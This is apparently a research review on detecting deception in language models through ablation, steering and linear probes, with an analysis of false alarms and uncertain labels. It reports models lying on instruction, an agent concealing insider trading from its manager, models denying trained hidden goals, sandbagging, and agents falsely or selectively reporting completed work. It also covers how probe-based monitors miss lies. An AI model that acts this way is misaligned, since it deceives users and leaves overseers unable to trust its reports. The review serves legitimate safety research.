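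Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, made a lying model tell the truth by setting parts of its computation to zero. They told Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to lie in answer to questions such as "What is the capital of Australia?" Between the user's question and the answer, a chat model processes a few fixed tokens that mark the start of its turn. At these tokens, the intermediate layers already favoured wrong answers such as Sydney. Each layer contains a part called an MLP, which processes every token separately. Zeroing the MLPs at these tokens in roughly the first 15 layers often made the model answer truthfully, but had much less effect when they told the model to be truthful. Attention passes information between tokens, and blocking attention from these tokens to the word "lie" or to "Australia" also disrupted the lying.

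The model has 1,024 attention heads, which carry information between tokens. Huan and colleagues selected heads one at a time, each time adding the one whose removal reduced lying the most. They used questions that the model got wrong less than 10 percent of the time when answering normally and more than 90 percent of the time when told to lie. With 12 of the selected heads set to zero, the model was wrong about as rarely as when answering normally, even when told to lie. This is better evidence than a switch from "True" to "False", because a bias towards one word cannot produce "Canberra" for one question and "golf" for another.

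The heads may still not be specific to deception. If they carry the instruction to lie from the prompt to the answer, zeroing them would have the same effect as deleting the instruction. The search also selected heads using the same effect that the experiment reports, which could exaggerate the result. The effect also appeared in one example with a longer answer. When asked for made-up answers about Jeff Bezos, the model described a line cook from New Orleans, but with 20 heads set to zero it described the founder of Amazon.

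Zeroing heads is different from subtracting a direction, but Huan and colleagues also tried steering. The table compares attempts to use steering to make lying models honest.

| Study | Model | Where steering was applied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huan and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Layers 10 to 15 | Honest answers rose from 20% to 60% |
| Luikham | Llama-3.1-70B | Layers 19 to 32 | 86% to 97% of fabrications became honest |
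| Nyoma | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Several layers tried | 0 of 8 lies became true |
| Nyoma | GPT-2 small, trained to lie after a trigger word | One layer | Correct answers rose from 7.7 to 10 of 20 on average |

Model size could explain some of the conflict, since steering worked best on the largest model. But size cannot explain all of it, because steering also helped a little in GPT-2 small, which has less than a tenth as many parameters as Qwen2.5-1.5B. The prompts also differ. Huan and colleagues compared pairs such as a request to describe the capital of France factually and a request to describe it but call it Berlin. These prompts have more in common than a role-play and a plain question do, so the resulting direction should contain less that is irrelevant to lying. Spreading the steering over several layers may also allow a larger total change before the output breaks down. No study has varied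 these factors one at a time. Nyoma's result shows that a good probe does not guarantee a useful steering direction, but the other results make it unlikely that steering fails for deception in general.

### Whether misleading someone affects the answer

Making a model answer truthfully does not show that it had been deceiving anyone. Shkolnikov describes four errors researchers can make when inferring a deceptive mechanism from behaviour, and tests each with Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B.

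"Deferred commitment" means treating a later report as evidence of an earlier hidden choice. Shkolnikov told the models to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". Every run had the same text up to that point, and therefore the same internal state, but the later answers were spread across the ten options, so the models had not made a secret choice. When the prompt specified a choice, the models gave that option about 99.9 percent probability. Deferred commitment may help explain why Luikham's probe failed at the last prompt token, since the model might not have settled on a lie by then.

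"Selection misattribution" means attributing an output to the model's preference when it came from random sampling. In questions about an equipment log, the sampling rule often excluded the false answer. When the rule allowed it, about one in five sampled answers was false, and some of these came from states in which the model preferred the truth. "Utility misattribution" means assuming that a model prefers a false answer because of what it gains by misleading someone. Gemma's tendency to answer "True" in the experiment by Tiwari and colleagues could lead to this error.

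"Emergence misattribution" means crediting the model with a strategy that came from its prompt or training. Shkolnikov tested two prompts in a stock-trading scenario. Both gave the model a motive for concealing an insider tip, but only one told it to attribute the trade to public analysis. That instruction raised the preference for concealment by 48 percentage points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen. Experiments on instructed lying also supply the strategy, so they can't show that a model would devise one itself.

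The test most relevant to production uses the same scenario. The model plays Alpha, a trading system that has bought shares after a tip about a secret merger. Its manager, Amy, asks whether it had non-public information. In one version of the prompt, Amy knows only what Alpha reports about the origin of the trade. In the other, she has already received the message about the merger. The truth and the possible answers are the same in both versions, and Alpha keeps its gains whatever it reports. Shkolnikov measured the preference for concealment before any sampling, as

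*q* = *P*(*D*) / (*P*(*D*) + *P*(*T*)),

where *D* is the concealing answer and *T* the truthful one. Amy's ignorance of the tip raised *q* by an average of 33 percentage points in Gemma and 13 in Qwen.

A feature that merely favours the word "No" would favour it regardless of what Amy knew, and so would a mechanism that produces falsehoods indiscriminately. If a model conceals more when concealment can succeed, whatever causes its answer must be sensitive to whether anyone will be misled, which is part of what distinguishes deception from falsehood. Flipping "True" to "False" provides no evidence of this sensitivity, because the True/False test never varies what the recipient knows.

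The size of the effect depended on the wording of the question. It was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen when admitting the tip meant answering "Yes", but 8 and 1 when it meant answering "No". If Amy's knowledge also made the models favour "Yes" in general, it would increase the effect in the first case and reduce it in the second. Averaging the two roughly cancels such a bias, so the averages of 33 and 13 points are better estimates of the effect on concealment.

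The models could also be more truthful when Amy knows about the tip because that prompt repeats the correct answer to her question, that Alpha heard of the merger before it was public. This reminder could have that effect even if Amy's beliefs had no effect on their answers. Shkolnikov's follow-up on the role of those beliefs was inconclusive. Because the experiments changed the prompt and not the activations, they also don't show which part of the model responds to what Amy knows.

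## Whether a flag that only correlates with deception is still useful

A developer who wants to catch lies may not need to know which signals cause them. Sharkey and colleagues therefore see a use for methods that flag both the features that recognize deception and the mechanisms that produce it. They add that evaluators may not have to describe the whole network, and that even an imperfect method can suggest where to look next.

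The argument works only if something the method flags is active whenever the model itself deceives, a premise they do not state. In the toy model, *r* is 1 on every lie the model tells, so an alarm based on *r* catches all of them even though *r* causes none. The alarm also goes off on the novel, which takes a reviewer some time to check. But if the model could lie while *r* stayed at 0, the alarm would miss those lies and nobody would have a reason to look for them. The labelled features that stayed inactive while Gemma lied about its role in Secret Hitler failed in this way. Sharkey and colleagues come close to the premise when they ask, in another of their open questions, how researchers can validate that learned features capture all concerning patterns of reasoning.

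### The cost of false alarms

Suppose a model writes 100,000 responses, 100 of them deceptive, and a flag catches 95 of the deceptive ones. Its recall (the share of deceptive responses it catches) is 95 percent. Suppose also that 2 percent of the 99,900 honest responses discuss deception, and that the flag fires on half of those and on no other honest response. That makes 999 false alarms, a false positive rate (the share of honest responses it flags) of 1 percent. Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms, about 9 percent, are correct.

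This is good enough for choosing which responses people review. About one in 12 flagged responses is a lie, compared with one in a thousand responses overall, so reviewers can find 95 lies by reading 1,094 flagged responses instead of about 95,000 random ones. Many false alarms would also be quick to dismiss, because a reader can see that the response is, for example, a summary of a detective novel.

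The same flag would be a poor basis for blocking responses automatically. It would block more than ten honest responses for every lie. People with a legitimate interest in deception, such as novelists and fraud investigators, would lose half of the model's honest answers on the subject.

A developer also could not use the flag to certify that a model is honest. A model that never deceived anyone would set off about 1,000 alarms in the same traffic, against 1,094 for the model that lied 100 times. If the share of the honest model's responses that were about deception rose from 2 to 2.2 percent, it would set off more alarms than the model that lied. Reviewing the alarms would help, but if reviewers found no lies, the model might still be lying in a way the flag misses. If the flag missed 5 percent of lies at random, it would be very unlikely to miss all 100, but its misses may not be random,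 and it could miss every lie of a particular kind. Training a model against the flag can make the flag even less reliable, because the model may learn to deceive without setting it off.

### Probes trained on instructions to deceive

The rates in this example are close to those that Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) reported in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, the starting point for much of the later work. They gave Llama-3.3-70B the same factual statements after instructing it to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, and trained a linear probe to tell the two conditions apart. They then tested the probe on scenarios where the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation, and found an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.999. At a threshold that flagged 1 percent of ordinary chat responses, the probe caught 95 to 99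 percent of deceptive responses. However, those chats had nothing to do with deception, so the false positive rate would probably be higher in traffic that includes novels and fraud cases.

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) rebuilt this probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and found that it flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. Its average AUROC across ten test datasets was only 0.689. They then trained probes with other pairs of instructions, some aimed at particular types of deception, such as concealment, bluffing or lying under pressure. The best single probe averaged 0.721 across the ten datasets. Choosing the best type-specific probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797.

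Natarajan and colleagues made the second choice after seeing the results, so some of the larger gain may be luck. But the probe that did best on half of a dataset was also the best on the other half 45 percent of the time, compared with about 6 percent by chance. They also generated test data for 16 known types of deception, and on 12 of them the probe designed for that type beat the general one.

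The general probe did worst on a dataset that pressures models to contradict facts they know. Its AUROC there was 0.374, so it tended to give honest answers higher deception scores than lies. In one example, the prompt told the model to protect Boeing's reputation, but the model truthfully answered a question about software faults in the 737 MAX. The general probe flagged this answer as deceptive, while a probe trained on instructions to tell overt lies did not. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the general probe may react when a model tells the truth in a role that calls for a lie.

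The activations did contain information that could separate the two groups. Probes trained on part of a dataset scored at least 0.993 on the rest in nine cases out of ten, although they may have relied on quirks of that dataset. But a flag trained on one kind of deception may miss another, which fits Luikham's finding that instructed and spontaneous deception share only part of their representation.

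Natarajan and colleagues found that the choice of instructions explained about 71 percent of the variation in how well probes performed, while the choice of facts explained 2.5 percent. They conclude that the probes detect an intent to deceive rather than the content of the statements. But the researchers, not the model, chose the statements in the training examples. They used the same statement in both conditions and left out its last few tokens, so only the instruction differed. A probe that had merely learned to recognize an instruction to deceive would show the same pattern.

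### A probe that can only recognize deception

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of how far recognition alone can go. It gave models everyday tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment applications, and added pressures such as an order from someone in authority or a tool that failed. It compared what each model reported to the user with the record of what the model had done. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its query quota without deleting a single email, then reported that it had deleted all the eligible threads.

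Zhang and colleagues ran transcripts written by Gemini models through GLM-4.7-Flash and trained probes on GLM's activations. GLM had not written the transcripts and was not misleading anyone, so none of its computations were producing the deception. The probe for false claims still reached an AUROC of 0.979 on 37 runs with false claims and 295 without. A high AUROC is therefore not evidence that a probe has found a mechanism that produces deception. The result also supports the argument for correlational flags, because a probe that could only recognize deception detected real cases of it.

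GLM could recognize these false claims because the transcript contained the evidence against them, such as an error message a few turns before a report of success. Another language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, labeled the same runs largely from the same record, so the probe had to reproduce a judgment that a reader of the text could make. Gemini assessed whether a report was misleading, not whether the model meant to mislead, so some of the 37 runs may involve a model that mistook a planned action for a completed one.

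The AUROC also makes the probe look more useful than it would be as a monitor. It summarizes performance over all thresholds, but when deception is rare, only thresholds with few false alarms are practical. At a false positive rate of 5 percent, the probe caught all 37 runs with a false claim. At 2 percent it caught 21, and at 1 percent it caught 7. These figures are rough because there were so few positive cases.

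These results are also hard to compare with others because Zhang and colleagues measured false positives per turn but recall per run. Runs averaged 16 turns. If each turn had an independent 2 percent chance of a false alarm, about 28 percent of honest runs would contain at least one. The high AUROC suggests that the true share is much lower, perhaps because false alarms cluster in a few runs.

Most of this evidence concerns outright false claims. A combined detector that also covered concealment and evasive wording caught 35.9 percent of deceptive runs at the 2 percent threshold. But its test included only two more positive runs than the test of the false-claim probe, so the result provides little evidence about the other forms of deception.

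### Lies that the text does not reveal

A probe on a model that only reads a transcript cannot be expected to catch a lie that nothing in the transcript contradicts. For example, a model's denial that it has a hidden goal may be true from one model and false, in the same words, from another. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) tested probes on such denials, using versions of Qwen3.6-27B that they or other researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it.

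The probes were trained on about 153,000 transcripts, about half of which contained a falsehood, usually one that earlier text contradicted. The most flexible probe was a small neural network that read activations from six layers and many tokens. Each response was scored by appending a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and comparing the probe's output when the answer was filled in as "Yes" with its output when it was "No".

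In one comparison, two models denied having the same goal, and only one of them had it. The probe separated the true denials from the false ones with an AUROC of 0.995. Since the transcripts had the same structure, it must have used information about the model that wrote them. This result goes further than the replay test, but it still does not identify a mechanism that produces deception. The probe could separate the denials by detecting a signal that the model has the goal, even if that signal played no part in the denial.

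The probe was not clearly better than asking the model. Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested a simple method that compares the scores the model gives to "Yes" and "No" after the added question. Across eight models with hidden goals, this method had a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe.

A flag that works well in one context can fail in another, as it did with one of the eight models. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained this model to recommend a fictional cloud company, Bird Labs, when the system prompt identified the user as an enterprise customer, and to behave like the original model for free-tier customers. At a false positive rate of 2 percent, the probe caught 94 percent of the model's false denials of this goal to enterprise customers but only 2 percent of its denials to free-tier users, which is no better than flagging at random.

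Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the free-tier prompt activates a persona that "believes" it has no hidden goal. On that view, the denial is not a lie and the probe should not flag it. Their results for a model trained to underperform in mathematics lend this some support. The probe's AUROC on that model's denials was 0.63, but rose to 0.93 when the conversation already contained an example of the hidden behaviour. Still, an auditor who questioned the Bird Labs model only as a free-tier user would hear it deny the goal, get no alert from the probe and wrongly conclude that the model had no hidden goal.

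The probes did better at monitoring agents instructed to secretly carry out a harmful task. On one set of tests, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language model monitoring the agents' actions, and the probe took far less compute to run. The comparison was not quite even, because the language models read the transcripts without the agents' system prompts or reasoning, whereas the probe used activations from agents whose instructions included the secret task.

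The table applies some of these rates to the 100,000 responses in the earlier example, as though every rate were per response.

| Flag | False positive rate | Lies caught | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier example | 1% | 95 of 100 | 999 | 8.7% |
| Zhang and colleagues, false claims | 1% | 19 of 100 | 999 | 1.9% |
| Zhang and colleagues, false claims | 2% | 57 of 100 | 1,998 | 2.8% |
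| Hollinsworth and colleagues, enterprise tier | 2% | 94 of 100 | 1,998 | 4.5% |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues, free tier | 2% | 2 of 100 | 1,998 | 0.1% |

Even the weaker result for false claims would help a reviewer, who would find a lie only 0.1 percent of the time by reading at random. The flag in the last row does no better than random reading, although it produces as many false alarms as the flag in the row above.

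### Uncertain labels

To measure recall, researchers must know which responses are deceptive. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers do not yet have the examples they need for strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something.

One difficulty is that deceptive behaviour may be a conditioned response. An opossum plays dead by instinct, while a poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will believe. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may be more like the opossum. To test for this, Smith and colleagues recommend changing what the model believes and checking whether its behaviour changes, much as Shkolnikov varied what Alpha's manager knew.

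Role-play makes labelling harder still. In the insider-trading scenario that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used, the model is told to act as a trading bot and may treat the scenario as fiction in which nobody is really deceived. In another scenario, Gemini 2.5 Pro played a secret service agent who assures the President that classified documents are safe. It wrote the reply like a scene from a novel, describing the agent's posture and voice. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who was likely to have written prompts from the same benchmark, it often guessed an AI safety researcher, which it seldom did for prompts from real applications. They caution that a model may not consider whether a scenario is realistic until someone asks.

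A prompt may also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and found it very hard to make it abandon the claim. A researcher might label the claim a lie because Gemini normally identifies itself correctly, but Gemini may have believed it. Because of these problems, the premise of the correlational argument remains untested in the most important case, when a model strategically deceives its developers. We can't infer from high recall on role-played deception how often the same flag would fire in that case.

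Some researchers label answers as deceptive or honest using the reasoning a model writes before it answers, since that reasoning may include a statement of a plan to deceive. But if every deceptive example contains such a statement, a probe can succeed by recognizing the statement, and it may then miss deception when the statement is absent.

Another workaround is to look for known falsehoods, statements that the model believes to be false, without deciding whether it intends to deceive. These are easier to elicit than strategic deception, and Hollinsworth and colleagues built their dataset around them. This approach misses deception by omission. In one run in *AgentDecept*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 added songs to a playlist as requested, abandoned the requested removals after a notice threatened its future eligibility, and reported only the additions. Smith and colleagues suggest asking follow-up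 questions and applying a falsehood detector to the answers. If a user asked Claude whether it had also made the removals, it would have to admit that it hadn't, evade the question or state a falsehood.

Follow-up questions do not settle what a model believes. Training a model to answer wrongly after a trigger may change which answer it believes is right, and it is unclear whether a false statement in fiction should count as a falsehood. Similarly, when the model denies having the goal on Bird Labs' free tier, the denial is a knowing falsehood only if the model believes, in that context, that it has the goal.

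### Whether there is one thing to detect

*A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* questions whether deception corresponds to any single part of a model's computation. Saying that a model is deceiving someone describes it in terms of beliefs and aims, whereas interpretability research describes how it computes its output. The two descriptions sometimes match neatly. For example, chat models appear to have a direction in activation space that controls whether they refuse a request.

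Deception could consist of several simpler states, or the model could compute it in different ways depending on a question's wording. It might also depend on the computation as a whole. For example, a chess program that searches through possible moves can rank one move above another, although no single part of its algorithm represents that ranking.

This is a greater problem for finding a mechanism that produces deception than for building a flag, which only needs a signal that reliably accompanies deception. But if different lies depend on different computations, one signal is less likely to accompany them all. The poor transfer that Natarajan and colleagues found is consistent with this, though their narrow training data could also explain it. When Hollinsworth and colleagues added more data from the same 28 sources, their probes kept improving until they had used the full training set.

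The essay proposes breaking strategic deception into the abilities it requires, such as modelling what a user believes, and looking for each one separately. Models use these abilities often enough that researchers can train classifiers on them without waiting for a model to scheme. But a model also needs to track what a student believes to correct the student's misunderstanding, so a flag based on that ability alone would often fire on honest answers.
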